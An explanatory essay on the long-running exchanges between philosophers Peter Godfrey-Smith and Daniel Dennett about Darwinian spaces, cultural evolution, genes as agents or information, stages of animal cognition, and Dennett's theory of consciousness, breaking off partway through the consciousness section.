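# Peter Godfrey-Smith and Daniel Dennett on evolution, minds and consciousness

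## The two philosophers and the idea of Darwinian spaces

Peter Godfrey-Smith (born 1965) and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) are philosophers who tried to explain minds as products of evolution. They agreed about a good deal, but for two decades they argued in print about what natural selection is, whether human culture evolves by it, how minds developed in stages, and what consciousness is. Much of the argument uses a diagram called the Darwinian space, which Godfrey-Smith devised for problems in biology and Dennett later used for a history of culture.

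Dennett studied at Harvard and Oxford, taught at the University of California, Irvine, from 1965 to 1971, and spent nearly all the rest of his career at Tufts University in Massachusetts, according to the obituary in Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. He wrote for general readers as much as for colleagues. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is named after his method of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he applied natural selection well beyond biology, and in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he tried to trace the whole path from the first replicating molecules to human science and art.

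Godfrey-Smith comes from Sydney and took his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 1991. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) lists posts at Stanford, the Australian National University, Harvard and the City University of New York before his return to the University of Sydney. His early work is more technical than Dennett's, and he wrote some of it with biologists. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) won him the Lakatos Award, a prize for books in the philosophy of science. He also studies octopuses in the field, and that work led to two books for general readers, *Other Minds* (2016) and *Metazoa* (2020).

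Both men were materialists, meaning that they took minds to be wholly part of the physical world. They expected anything that evolved to have partial versions, so they distrusted definitions that sort the world into things that have a feature and things that lack it. Dennett was also a functionalist and an illusionist. Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Illusionism is the view that consciousness seems to have special private qualities but does not, so we need to explain why it seems to have them. Much of the later disagreement about consciousness depends on these two views.

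The main dates are these:

- 1998: Godfrey-Smith publishes "Maternal Effects", an essay on *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.
- 2009: Godfrey-Smith introduces Darwinian spaces in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.
- 2011: The journal *Biology and Philosophy* carries a symposium on the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, with a review by Dennett and a reply by Godfrey-Smith.
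- 2014: Dennett convenes ten researchers, Godfrey-Smith among them, for a workshop on cultural evolution at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico.
- 2017: Dennett publishes *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which makes heavy use of the spaces.
- 2018: Godfrey-Smith publishes "Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution", a chapter on Dennett's ranking of minds.
- 2019: Dennett reviews *Other Minds*.

Godfrey-Smith's list of publications, which runs to March 2021, contains no review of the 2017 book, though it includes only some of his magazine pieces. His published doubts about cultural evolution, discussed below, all predate that book, and some concern positions that Dennett later revised.

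### The recipe and its five parameters

Biologists have long summarized natural selection as a short list of conditions. Godfrey-Smith starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's version, which Pigliucci (2009) gives in a review also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The members of a population must vary, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Any collection of things that meets these conditions, even one without genes or life, can evolve by natural selection, and Godfrey-Smith calls it a Darwinian population.

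The recipe is too broad. The philosopher Kim Sterelny points out in the 2011 symposium that the cells in a single worker ant satisfy it: they divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, mutations make them differ, and some mutations affect how readily a cell divides. Yet selection among these cells will never produce anything like an eye or a wing. Godfrey-Smith therefore separates populations that barely meet the conditions from what he calls paradigm cases, in which selection can build complicated new structures. Five parameters account for most of the difference.

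| Parameter | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Copying errors undo improvements faster than selection can accumulate them |
| V, variation | How much the members differ | Selection has no differences to act on |
| α, competition in reproduction | How far one member's reproductive success affects another's | A better variant can multiply without displacing a worse one |
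| C, continuity | Whether small changes in a member make only small changes in its fitness | No path of small improvements leads anywhere, and the population gets stuck |
| S, dependence on intrinsic character | How far success in reproducing comes from a member's own make-up | Success becomes a matter of luck or position, and the population drifts |

Heredity does not have to be perfect for selection to work. Suppose that parents ten centimetres taller than average have children who are, on average, five centimetres taller. Half the advantage disappears in each generation, but selection for height still has an effect. But below some level of fidelity, the losses exceed the gains, which biologists call an "error catastrophe". Godfrey-Smith illustrates S with two individuals who are nearly identical inside. Lightning strikes one, and the other has a large family. They differ in reproductive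 success, but not because of anything about them, so selection cannot build on the difference.

C is the least intuitive of the five. Biologists picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points stand for slightly different organisms. On a smooth slope a population can climb by small steps. On rugged ground a small change in the organism may cause a large and unpredictable change in fitness, so one success is no guide to where the next lies.

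A Darwinian space is a cube with three such parameters as its edges. In the best-known version, the edges are H, C and S. Paradigm cases sit in the corner where all three are high, and the most marginal cases sit in the opposite corner. Only three parameters fit in a drawing, so the reader has to assume that the others are high. The positions are rough judgements, and there is no formula for combining the scores. The cube makes it possible to compare cases without first deciding whether each one "really" counts as Darwinian.

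### Bodies, groves and herds

Reproduction can also be a matter of degree, and Godfrey-Smith drew a second cube to represent this, with axes B, G and I. B is bottleneck, the narrowing of life to a small beginning, often a single cell, between generations. G is reproductive specialisation, the division between the parts that can found a new generation and the parts that cannot. I is integration, how far the parts depend on one another and work as a unit.

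Humans score high on all three. Each of us begins as one fertilised egg, only eggs and sperm lead to a new person, and a severed arm does not survive on its own. Oaks are near us in the cube, as is *Volvox*, a green alga that forms small balls of cells. An aspen grove is further away. It spreads by sending up new trunks from a shared root system, so a new trunk does not start as a single cell, and it is hard to say whether the grove has reproduced or merely grown. A buffalo herd is further away still. A herd can split in two, but the new herd starts with many animals, most adults can breed, and a buffalo can survive leaving the herd.

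The cells inside a human body form a Darwinian population of their own, and they illustrate what Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. Their remote ancestors were free-living single cells that competed with one another, a history that Dennett later stressed in the case of neurons. The cells still divide and copy their DNA with great fidelity, so H remains high. But α has fallen, because cells in a healthy body do not multiply at their neighbours' expense. S has also fallen, because a cell's long-term reproductive success depends on where it ended up in the body. A cell that gives rise to eggs or sperm may have descendants a thousand generations later, while a liver cell will have none. This connects the two cubes, since a high G for the body brings with it a low S for its cells. Over evolutionary time, the cells moved away from the paradigm corner as the bodies they make up moved towards it.

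Cancer reverses the movement locally, since tumour cells compete and those with the right mutations outcompete the others. Godfrey-Smith sees similar transitions in the origin of complex cells, which formed when one microbe began living inside another, and in insect colonies whose workers leave reproduction to a queen. He insists that nothing aims at these outcomes.

### What Dennett wanted to add

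Dennett's 2011 review is unusually warm. He called the book the "most thought-provoking" in its field that he had read in a long time. He thought Darwinian spaces were probably its most valuable contribution, with de-Darwinizing a close second, and said he expected to use the spaces a lot. He also complained at length about Godfrey-Smith's resistance to describing genes as agents or as information, but his other criticisms were proposals for new axes to add to the spaces.

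One of these runs from material to formal reproduction. When a bacterium divides, its own matter goes into its offspring. A prion, the misfolded protein behind mad cow disease, instead causes proteins that are already present to fold in the same wrong way, so it passes on its shape but not its matter. Godfrey-Smith had discussed prions and accepted that formal reproduction can support Darwinian evolution. Dennett answered that this was already the main point of the case for memes. A meme, in the sense the biologist Richard Dawkins gave the word in 1976, is a unit of culture, such as a tune or a word, treated as something that people copy and that undergoes selection. A person who picks up a tune from someone else receives no material from them either.

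Dennett's other axis runs from persistence to replication. Before anything on Earth could copy itself, some chemical cycles and membranes lasted longer or grew larger than others, and he thought that this alone could create the conditions for selection. He compared this to the student body at Tufts, which keeps some characteristics and loses others as students come and go, but never has offspring. Godfrey-Smith had allowed that a group that merely persists may turn into something new, but said that persistence is less strongly linked to novelty than reproduction is. Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith gave no grounds for this claim.

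However, a passage that Dennett quotes for another purpose supports Godfrey-Smith's ranking. In it, Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can make a new variant more likely to arise. If an improvement spreads to a million individuals, the next improvement can occur in any of them, but if one improved thing simply lasts, the next improvement can occur only in that thing. The ranking is still compatible with the point Dennett most needed, because a weak process can still have come first.

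Dennett also sketched a space for culture, prompted by Godfrey-Smith's remark that cultural items behave less like a population when power is more unequal. He compared large bodies of ideas, such as theories and religions, to multicellular organisms, because their parts are so tightly integrated that treating each one as a separate competitor explains less and less.

### From blind copying to deliberate design

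That sketch grew into the central picture of Dennett's last big book. In his 2013 talk *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, Dennett described a cube with the earliest human culture in one corner. People there understood little of what they were doing, new practices arose by wide and random trial and error, and any order was local. He placed Turing, Gaudí, Einstein and Picasso in the opposite corner, and quoted Picasso's boast that he did not search but found. Dennett thought the boast was false of Picasso and everyone else. The corner represents an ideal of pure intelligent design that real people approach but never reach.

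The published version appears in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Rathkopf (2017) explains in *Mental Evolution*, a review of the book, that Dennett introduces the spaces in his seventh chapter, draws several, and uses one to present his main thesis about culture. Its axes are how far people comprehend the changes in their culture, how far the search for new variants is directed rather than random, and how far control comes from the top down. Shifts in pronunciation lie near zero on all three because nobody plans them and few speakers notice them, while a proof in number theory lies near the maximum. Dennett's cube is the reverse of Godfrey-Smith's, with the most Darwinian cases at the low corner.

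The book follows a path through this cube. Before life there was only differential persistence, as when repeated freezing and thawing sorts stones into circles on Arctic ground. Replication brought natural selection, and with it organisms that do clever things without understanding them, which Dennett calls competence without comprehension. The first memes spread among our ancestors much as viruses do, whether or not they were useful. Brains became better at imitating, and people combined memes into larger structures that served as tools for thinking. Eventually people could examine their memes, criticise them and make new ones on purpose. The path then turns back towards competence without comprehension, because machine learning now produces designs that work for reasons its users cannot state.

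Most of human life falls in the middle of the cube. A good example from Rathkopf is the discovery by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel that certain brain cells respond to lines. They knew a great deal and were running a planned experiment, but they made the discovery by chance, because of a crack in one of the glass slides they were showing to an animal. The three axes can describe this mix, so we don't have to choose between calling it insight and calling it blind luck. The same reasoning gives Dennett an answer to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had objected that too much of culture comes from rational decisions for memes to explain it. Dennett can agree that people make rational decisions and treat those decisions as a late product of earlier memes.

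### Godfrey-Smith's doubts and the case of words

Godfrey-Smith never denied that some cultural change is Darwinian, but he wrote in the 2009 book that "Darwinism is not likely to unify and transform the social sciences". His reasons follow from his own parameters. Pigliucci notes that S is low when a song spreads because a record company paid to promote it. H falls when a person takes ideas from many people and intelligently reworks them into something that doesn't closely resemble any of its sources, and on this view, enough intelligence makes the Darwinian pattern disappear.

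Godfrey-Smith also rejected the assumption that evolution needs replicators, things copied with high fidelity over many generations. Tall parents can have tallish children, for example, and selection can act on height even if every individual is unique. Dennett asked for a mechanism that would produce this resemblance without an underlying replicator. He also asked why replication could not come in degrees, with these cases near zero. The second point is fair, but in making it Dennett concedes Godfrey-Smith's claim that a population can evolve without replicators in the strict sense. The concession also helps Dennett, since most cultural items would fail a strict test of copying. David Queller, the biologist in the symposium, disagreed with Godfrey-Smith about much else but agreed with him on this.

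In "Darwinism and Cultural Change" (2012), Godfrey-Smith argued that different kinds of explanation apply at different scales, and he applied the same idea to the Santa Fe workshop. His *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* distinguishes the psychology of individuals, the spread of a practice through a population, and the splitting or extinction of whole cultures. People may reconstruct a technique from hints rather than copy it, and the technique may still improve over generations as if they had copied it. Widespread understanding would undermine the Darwinian account, because if people are clever enough to pick or reinvent good designs for themselves, the designs will recur and improve without selection. He expected talk of memes to survive in informal summaries of changes that nobody much understood, but doubted that it would support real theory.

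From 2011 onwards, Dennett replied that words are the best case. A child hears a new word first as a mere sound, then as a familiar sound, then as one that goes with certain situations, and after a few more hearings starts to say it. The word has several "parents", none of which passed on any matter, and variations in meaning or pronunciation pass to the next speaker. Words are also copied with high fidelity, because every language has a small stock of speech sounds and listeners assign each sound they hear to one of them. A mumbled or accented word is therefore repeated in standard form, and small errors disappear at each step instead of adding up. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, words have a high H, even though nobody designed the system.

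Words are a strong example, but much of culture lacks the feature that makes them so suitable. Rathkopf illustrates this with fashion. Dennett counts two items as copies of the same meme if people judge them similar. Nearly everyone agrees about spelling, but people differ about clothes, so a garment's success depends more on who happens to be looking than on the garment, and the result is drift. Drift cannot explain why a practice is well adapted, and explaining that was Dennett's chief reason for believing in memes. Dennett had already limited his claim by then. His 2011 review ends with him and Godfrey-Smith "close to harmony" on memes, which he thought most useful for the earliest culture and the simplest units. They still differed mostly over how much of culture memes help explain, and over whether asking what benefits the meme itself, rather than the people who carry it, adds anything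 to the explanation.

### Whether the axes can be wrong

Anyone can choose the axes of a Darwinian space, which raises doubt about what someone claims by drawing one. Rathkopf remarks that Dennett treats natural selection as a process in which nearly every interesting parameter can vary, and that this sometimes makes the empirical content hard to identify. Maung (2020), in a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, similarly complains that if popular memes are by definition those that people copy most, then saying that popular memes spread tells us nothing.

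Godfrey-Smith's original cube is fairly safe from the charge, because he says what goes wrong when each parameter is low, and those claims could be false. If a population kept accumulating complex adaptations while offspring hardly resembled their parents, he would have to give up H as a condition.

Dennett's cube for culture is more open to criticism, because comprehension is not an ingredient of natural selection in the way that heredity is. Clever people can produce new variants deliberately, and a harsh market can still select among them. The biologist Peter Richerson made this point in a note to Dennett's workshop report, *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, describing places like Silicon Valley as "Darwinian pressure cookers" staffed by highly trained engineers. Dennett answered that this was what Darwin had called methodical selection, the kind that animal breeders practise, and that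 it lies some way from the paradigm because people's preconceptions narrow the search. His answer is a reasonable description of Silicon Valley, but it is hard to say what observation could have counted against it.

The same report records a disagreement about whether culture is becoming more or less Darwinian. Dennett held that it is de-Darwinizing, since people now understand and redesign more of what they inherit. Susan Blackmore, the psychologist who wrote *The Meme Machine*, held the opposite, since digital technology copies more accurately than people ever did and is starting to take over the search for new designs. Dennett was judging culture by comprehension and Blackmore by fidelity, and culture can rise on both axes at once. The question of which way it is moving has no single answer until someone says how to weigh one axis against the other.

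Fieldwork can provide evidence on the narrower question of how well people understand the tools and customs they depend on. Workshop participants disagreed about this. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thought people understand little, while Sterelny, who stressed teaching and apprenticeship, thought they understand more. Rathkopf cites a people of nineteenth-century eastern Australia who followed a long recipe to make flour from the spore cases of a fern. Only a few of the steps, including mixing the flour with ash, made the food digestible, and nobody who followed the recipe knew which. Dennett's account predicts this pattern for the low corner of his cube, but one recipe is weak evidence for a claim about culture in general. Boyd and Sterelny still disagreed when the workshop ended.

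## Their disputes over agency, information and the stages of cognition

Dennett's most serious complaints against Godfrey-Smith in 2011 were about the language used to describe genes. Many biologists describe genes as agents with strategies, or as messages that parents send to their children. Godfrey-Smith thought both descriptions were misleading, while Dennett thought biology would be poorer without them. In 2018 they disagreed about Dennett's ranking of minds and whether evidence about what animals can learn supports it.

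### Genes as agents

Dennett thought biologists took the intentional stance towards genes when they asked what a gene would "want", much as a chess player can predict a computer's moves by assuming it wants to win. He thought their key question was "Cui bono?" ("who benefits?"), which he called central to all evolutionary thinking.

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith warned against picturing evolution as a contest between entities with agendas and goals. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, quotes him calling this picture "something of a trap", useful in places but hard to give up. Godfrey-Smith also borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis, a critic of such thinking, to describe the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

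In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett replied that he had expected the book to give many examples of talk about agents misleading biologists, but had found none. He did not mind that such talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical, because a Darwinian should not expect a sharp line between real agents and things that only somewhat resemble them. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used such talk himself when he wrote of higher levels of organisation that "suppress" the evolutionary activities of cells, and when he praised a colleague for explaining the origin of complex organisms by an "alignment of reproductive interests".

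The biologist David Queller gave an example that favours Dennett. People with two copies of the sickle cell gene get sickle cell disease, people with two copies of the ordinary version are vulnerable to malaria, and people with one of each escape both. It is hard to say what a whole person could be optimising here, but the reasoning is simple for the genes, because each version does well alongside the other and badly alongside a copy of itself.

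Godfrey-Smith replied that his target was narrower than his critics supposed. He objected to treating evolution itself as a contest among underlying agents that persist while bodies come and go, not to adaptation or the idea that organisms approach optimal solutions to their problems. He defended two of the four phrases that Dennett had quoted against him, including the one about suppression, as ordinary causal description. He granted Dennett's point about the other two, including "reproductive interests". He also admitted that he had not tallied the good and bad results of agential thinking in research, but he had a theoretical argument concerning altruism.

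Helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage, so it is puzzling that evolution produces it. The agential explanation is that help often goes to relatives, who probably carry the same gene for helping, so the gene benefits even when the helper loses out. This explanation treats the gene as a selfish agent. Godfrey-Smith wanted a case in which altruism spreads without any such gene.

He took one from the biologists Fletcher and Doebeli. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009), they imagine bacteria that can make a useful enzyme and share it, to their own detriment. Either of two genes, A and B, at different places in the genome, switches production on; a and b are the inactive versions. Bacteria with both A and B die, so the survivors are Ab and aB, which make the enzyme, and ab, which does not. An experimenter then pairs every Ab with an aB, and every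 ab with another ab.

In an invented example, a bacterium normally leaves 10 offspring, and making the enzyme reduces that by 3. The enzyme adds 4 offspring, shared equally between the two partners. A bacterium that produces alone regains only 2 of the 3 it loses, so this is a real sacrifice. When Ab meets aB, each loses 3, gains 2 from its own enzyme and 2 from its partner's, and leaves 11 offspring. Each ab leaves 10. A population of 80 ab, 10 Ab and 10 aB therefore produces 800, 110 and 110. The helpers rise from 20 per cent to nearly 22 per cent, and after fifteen generations they are the majority. Yet no carrier of A ever helped another carrier of A, and the same holds for B.

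The pairing does the work. If the same bacteria met at random, helpers would average 9.4 offspring and the rest 10.4, and helping would disappear. Fletcher and Doebeli give a general condition for groups of N members, where b is the total value of one helpful act and c is its cost:

(e_C + 1 − e_D) × b/N > c

Here e_C is the average number of other helpers in a helper's group, and e_D is the average number of helpers that a non-helper meets. With the pairing above, the left side is (1 + 1 − 0) × 4/2 = 4, which exceeds the cost of 3. With random meetings it is only 2. The formula doesn't include whether the helpers share a gene. Kinship matters because relatives tend to meet, but anything else that brings helpers together has the same effect.

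Godfrey-Smith answered the obvious objection that this is mere reciprocity, or that A and B form a selfish partnership. He regarded reciprocity as part of ordinary natural selection, with no need for a hidden agent, and said that "partnership" adds nothing true to the fact that the two types meet and benefit each other. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, disputes the vocabulary, arguing that Fletcher and Doebeli's approach introduces a new concept of altruism, under which reciprocal help counts as genuine altruism.

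The example is also, as its inventors say, "very artificial", and one can quickly find its weak point through agential thinking, by asking what a cheat would do. An Ab bacterium with a further mutation that stopped production but left its pairing unchanged would leave 12 offspring instead of 11, so the mutation would spread. *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers* (2017) reports a similar result for help between two species. In its models, selection always favours genes that suppress the help if helpers find each other through a single gene in each species, though help can persist when the matching extends across the whole genome. But asking what would happen to a mutation that stopped production also reveals the weakness in the bacterial example, and this is the style of reasoning Godfrey-Smith recommended in 2009.

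So "Cui bono?" is a good way to come up with hypotheses, and the sickle cell case shows that it can be the easiest way. It isn't central to all evolutionary thinking, since the bacteria evolve altruism without the kind of beneficiary we look for when we ask it. Veit thinks Dennett exaggerated in suggesting that Godfrey-Smith had no argument, but agrees with him that such severe disapproval needed real cases of biologists going wrong. Godfrey-Smith still didn't provide any in his reply.

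### Hal and the stolen submarine

Dennett followed the biologist George Williams in holding that a gene is the information a strand of DNA carries, not the strand itself. He thought genes were like poems, in that it makes no sense to ask what a poem weighs, though every printed copy weighs something. Godfrey-Smith took genes to be strands of DNA, so on his view a gene and its copy are two similar objects.

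In April 2010 Dennett sent Godfrey-Smith a thought experiment. Herb and Alice want a baby. A laboratory sequences their genomes, and a computer program shuffles the sequences as bodies do when they make sperm and eggs. The program combines a virtual sperm with a virtual egg, a machine builds the resulting DNA, and doctors place it in a human egg. The baby is named Hal. His parents' genes reached him only as the letters A, C, G and T in a computer, and could have travelled by satellite. Dennett thought that Hal was plainly their child, and that a baby with the same genome by sheer coincidence would not be, because only Hal had received information from Herb and Alice.

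Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal was their child, but rejected the explanation. He wrote that parenthood depends on structure in the parents causing similar structure in the offspring. A computer could also blend a description of Herb's face with one of Alice's and build a robot with the resulting face. In both cases someone uses an information-processing device to re-create a structure, whereas normal human reproduction does this by other means. When the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome a few weeks later, Godfrey-Smith wrote "Here is little Hal" in an email telling Dennett the news.

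Dennett was "bemused", since re-creating structure at a distance seemed to him close to the definition of what information does. In his example, an enemy obtains the design of our new submarine. A spy may have copied the blueprints, sent them by radio in dots and dashes, or memorised them and walked across the border. We might trace the information from Bethesda to Beirut to Bern without learning what medium or code carried it on each leg. He added that engineers can replace the ropes between a ship's wheel and its rudder with radio links. He concluded that if an information processor can replace part of a process, that is "as good as a proof" that the process was a transmission of information all along.

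In his published reply, Godfrey-Smith denied that this follows, because people can use information processors to do things that usually happen in some other way. He then changed the spy story so that one technical problem determines most of the submarine's design. The spy smuggles out a single crucial part, and the enemy's engineers work out the rest from it. They re-create the structure without receiving a description or a code. Godfrey-Smith had earlier imagined a similar inheritance system, in which parents pass on samples of proteins and the offspring make more from them.

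He also separated two senses of "information". In the weak sense, one thing carries information about another whenever the two are correlated, as clouds are with rain. Inheritance involves information in this sense, but so does almost any causal process. The strong sense requires something like a message.

The Hal example shows that biological parenthood can survive a complete change in the material that links parent and child, which Godfrey-Smith accepted from the start. The example does not show that ordinary parents send their children a message, and the smuggled part is a good counterexample to the assumption that transmitting a design always requires a code. Dennett's claim holds in the weak sense of information, but in that sense little of it is specific to genes. The claim would be more interesting in the strong sense, but that would need a further argument.

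### Signs and their readers

Godfrey-Smith suggested what that argument would have to show. He favoured sender-receiver models, which explain signs by how they coordinate one party that produces the sign and another that responds to it. In these models, "a sign is only as real as its reader or user." This constraint applies to signs inside a brain or a cell as well as signs on paper, so the parties need not be people.

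Godfrey-Smith accepted a reasonable sense in which genes code for proteins, and the cell's protein-building machinery is a natural candidate for the reader of that code. It is harder to say who receives a genetic message passed between generations, because the offspring doesn't exist until the message has had its effects. He noted that others were working on an answer. If they failed, genes would carry information across generations only in the sense that clouds carry information.

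Dennett had faced the same constraint in 1978, when writing about psychology. He argued that a representation needs a user, so a mind full of representations seems to need a little person inside to read them, and another inside that one, without end. To avoid this regress, he suggested that the "data structures" of computer science might be representations that understand themselves. Godfrey-Smith thought Dennett had misunderstood the technology. A standard computer keeps its memory separate from its processor, so the representation is in one place and its reader is in another. The reader is just a very simple device that reads and writes, attached to a well-organised memory.

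This seems the better description of a standard computer, and it also removes the regress that worried Dennett. A processor that fetches a number, adds another to it and stores the result doesn't need a little person inside. Dennett later used the idea of a reader without objection. In *Comment on Spurrett* (2018), he distinguished a mere competition among an animal's preferences from the animal's noticing that competition. He wrote that noticing requires a "consumer" of a representation, but preferred not to argue about whether the competition itself represents anything.

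### The tower of generate and test

Dennett had argued since 1975 that wherever something becomes better adapted, a process of trial and error must lie at the bottom of it. Natural selection works this way across generations, and an animal that repeats what brought it food works this way within its own life. In the 1990s he arranged the possibilities in a tower:

- **Darwinian creatures** have fixed behaviour, and only natural selection can improve it.
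- **Skinnerian creatures** try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward.
- **Popperian creatures** try things out in their heads first, so that, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, their theories can "die in our stead".
- **Gregorian creatures** use tools for thinking that they get from others, above all language.

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks where the history of animals has the shape of a tower. Although evolution branches, its tree can contain a tower if each ability appears only in animals that already have the ability below it.

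Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett left out a stage. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food without trying anything out or being rewarded for an action. Godfrey-Smith calls animals with this ability Humean creatures, after David Hume, who thought that ideas which occur together come to prompt each other. This kind of learning takes very little machinery. One nerve cell might respond to food and make a second cell trigger salivation, while a third responds to the bell but has only a weak link to the second. If links grow stronger whenever the cells at both ends are active together, the bell will eventually trigger salivation without the food.

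Learning from reward demands more than associating events, because the animal must register the results of its actions and adjust what it does next time. An animal that could only associate events might notice that food arrives whenever a lever goes down, but it would have no reason to press the lever. Some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning, because an animal may also associate the feeling of pressing with the arrival of food. Godfrey-Smith concedes the practical difficulty but maintains that the abilities differ in principle.

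The evidence suggests that the Humean floor is real and lies below the Skinnerian one. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Associative learning appears in nearly every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and one study reports it in a sea anemone. Reports of learning from reward are less widespread. Bees, crabs and crickets can do it, but Perry, Barron and Cheng found no reports for spiders, wasps or any worm. A lack of reports is weak evidence that an animal lacks the ability, especially in species that few people have studied, but it counts for more in *C. elegans*, which is among the most studied animals.

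### Where the tower branches

Godfrey-Smith identifies several routes beyond the Skinnerian level, and an animal can take one without taking the others. He names most of them after philosophers and scientists.

| Kind of creature | What it can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carnapian | Learn abstract relations such as "larger than" | Bees |
| Tolmanian | Build a map of its surroundings | Rats, bees, perhaps octopuses |
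| Mimetic | Copy what others do | Tortoises, stingrays, perhaps octopuses |
| Pearlian | See that it could bring about an effect it has only watched | Two-year-old children |
| Popperian | Test actions in its head before choosing one | People, perhaps some mammals and birds |

Researchers have tested the Pearlian route most directly. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean creature learns to expect fruit when the wind blows, and a Skinnerian creature may happen to shake a branch one day and repeat what worked. A Pearlian creature sees at once that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, a puzzle box with the same kind of problem. Two-year-old children spotted the new action that would release the reward, but the crows did not, though they could learn it step by step when rewards followed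 their actions.

Imitation poses a different problem for the tower. Dennett placed learning from others on the top floor, but tortoises and stingrays can imitate, and neither is likely to test plans in its head. A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows how imitation could arise directly among Skinnerian creatures. Imitators spread at first because they avoid the effort and risk of trial and error. Once they are common, they increasingly copy each other, and when the environment changes they copy behaviour that no longer works. The population settles at a mixture of imitators and trial-and-error learners, and on average its members do no better than if nobody imitated.

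Godfrey-Smith also argues that Dennett misplaces the Popperian floor of his tower. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to rule out some actions before trying them, a test that fish and many other animals would pass. Godfrey-Smith objects that simple association would then be enough. This is a serious problem for the tower, because *C. elegans* would reach the third floor even though there is no evidence that it has reached the second. To keep the parallel with natural selection, something inside the animal has to assess the likely consequences of each action, and that ability is much harder to build.

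Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, found a similar difficulty with the account in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. If a Popperian creature isn't checking its ideas against the world, and has no little person inside to judge them, what selects among them?

Dennett responded to Godfrey-Smith's chapter in the same volume, and he also answered Clatterbuck. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) described the four creatures as "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds" and admitted that he had said too little about how one could evolve into the next. He suggested that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by immediate feeling, so that some options have a bad "smell". His example was the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill after eating something avoids its taste from then on. He called this a simple substitute for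 a model of the world and placed it between the Skinnerian and Popperian floors.

Godfrey-Smith's chapter discusses the same effect. *C. elegans* also learns to avoid food that has made it sick, and he suggests this could be plain association between a taste and a feeling of unease. If he is right, Dennett's halfway step may need nothing above the Humean floor. A feeling can rule out an option because of what happened before, without the animal having to work out what would happen next.

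Calling the creatures cartoons answers most complaints about the order of the floors. It doesn't protect Dennett's claim, which he maintained in the same reply, that any proper account of learning must repeat something like natural selection. Godfrey-Smith agrees that natural selection came first and built the rest, but the first kind of learning it built seems to have been association, which doesn't generate options and test them. Dennett's old claim holds if "at the bottom" means only that trial and error must come in somewhere, but it looks false as a claim about how each later improvement in learning works.

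It is still unclear which animals are Popperian, and the crows may be among them. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018) describes an experiment with eight birds that could see food but had only pieces too short to reach it. Four of them joined pieces into a working tool without training, and one later built tools from three and four pieces. Learning from direct reward cannot explain this. The researchers suggest that the birds may have simulated the result first, but say the process is not yet understood. If the birds did simulate it, crows can try out actions in their heads even though they failed the test that two-year-olds passed, and Godfrey-Smith's branching picture allows that combination.

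## What consciousness is, according to each

Dennett and Godfrey-Smith each had a theory that bears on whether a crow feels anything when it tries out actions in its head, but they said little about each other's theory. Godfrey-Smith's list of publications up to July 2026 contains no reply to Dennett's review of *Other Minds* and no title about Dennett's theory of consciousness. A comparison of the two theories therefore has to rely on works in which they mostly argued against other people.

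### No theatre in the brain

Dennett set out his theory in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In it he attacked the idea that signals from the senses become conscious by coming together in one place in the brain, which he called the Cartesian Theater. Few scientists would say that such a place exists, but Dennett thought that many still relied on the idea, for instance when they looked for the exact moment at which a sight or sound "enters" consciousness.

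Dennett's alternative was the multiple drafts model, in which many brain processes interpret incoming signals at the same time and keep revising their results. Once one process has detected that a spot is red, the brain doesn't have to show the red spot to an inner viewer. Some results last long enough to influence speech, memory and action, while others fade within moments. The brain never produces a final version that counts as the conscious one. Dennett later compared consciousness to fame. People are famous because of their effects on other people, and he thought a brain event was conscious because of its effects on the rest of the brain.

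He argued for this with an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a fraction of a second later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing one spot that moves and turns green about halfway. The puzzle is how the change can seem to happen before the second flash, when the brain has no information about the green spot until then.

There are two obvious explanations. Perhaps people experience two separate flashes, and the brain then overwrites the memory with one of a moving spot. Or perhaps the brain delays the experience until the green signal arrives, and then produces one of movement. Dennett argued that nothing could tell these explanations apart. People would give the same reports either way, and even a perfect brain scan would show the same events in the same order. He concluded that there was no real difference between them, because they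 would differ only if signals had to cross a line in the brain to become conscious, and he thought there was no such line.

The argument makes it hard to believe in a finishing line. Dennett's stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about which explanation is right, follows only if we also agree that a difference nobody could ever detect isn't a real difference.

### The user illusion

In the 2017 book, Dennett compared consciousness to a computer's desktop screen. The screen shows tan folders, though nothing inside the machine looks like one. Dragging a file into a folder still works, because the designers simplified what the machine does to suit the user. Dennett called this a user illusion, and thought evolution had given each species a similar simplified version of its world. The philosopher Thomas Nagel quotes the main passages in a review for The New York Review of Books.

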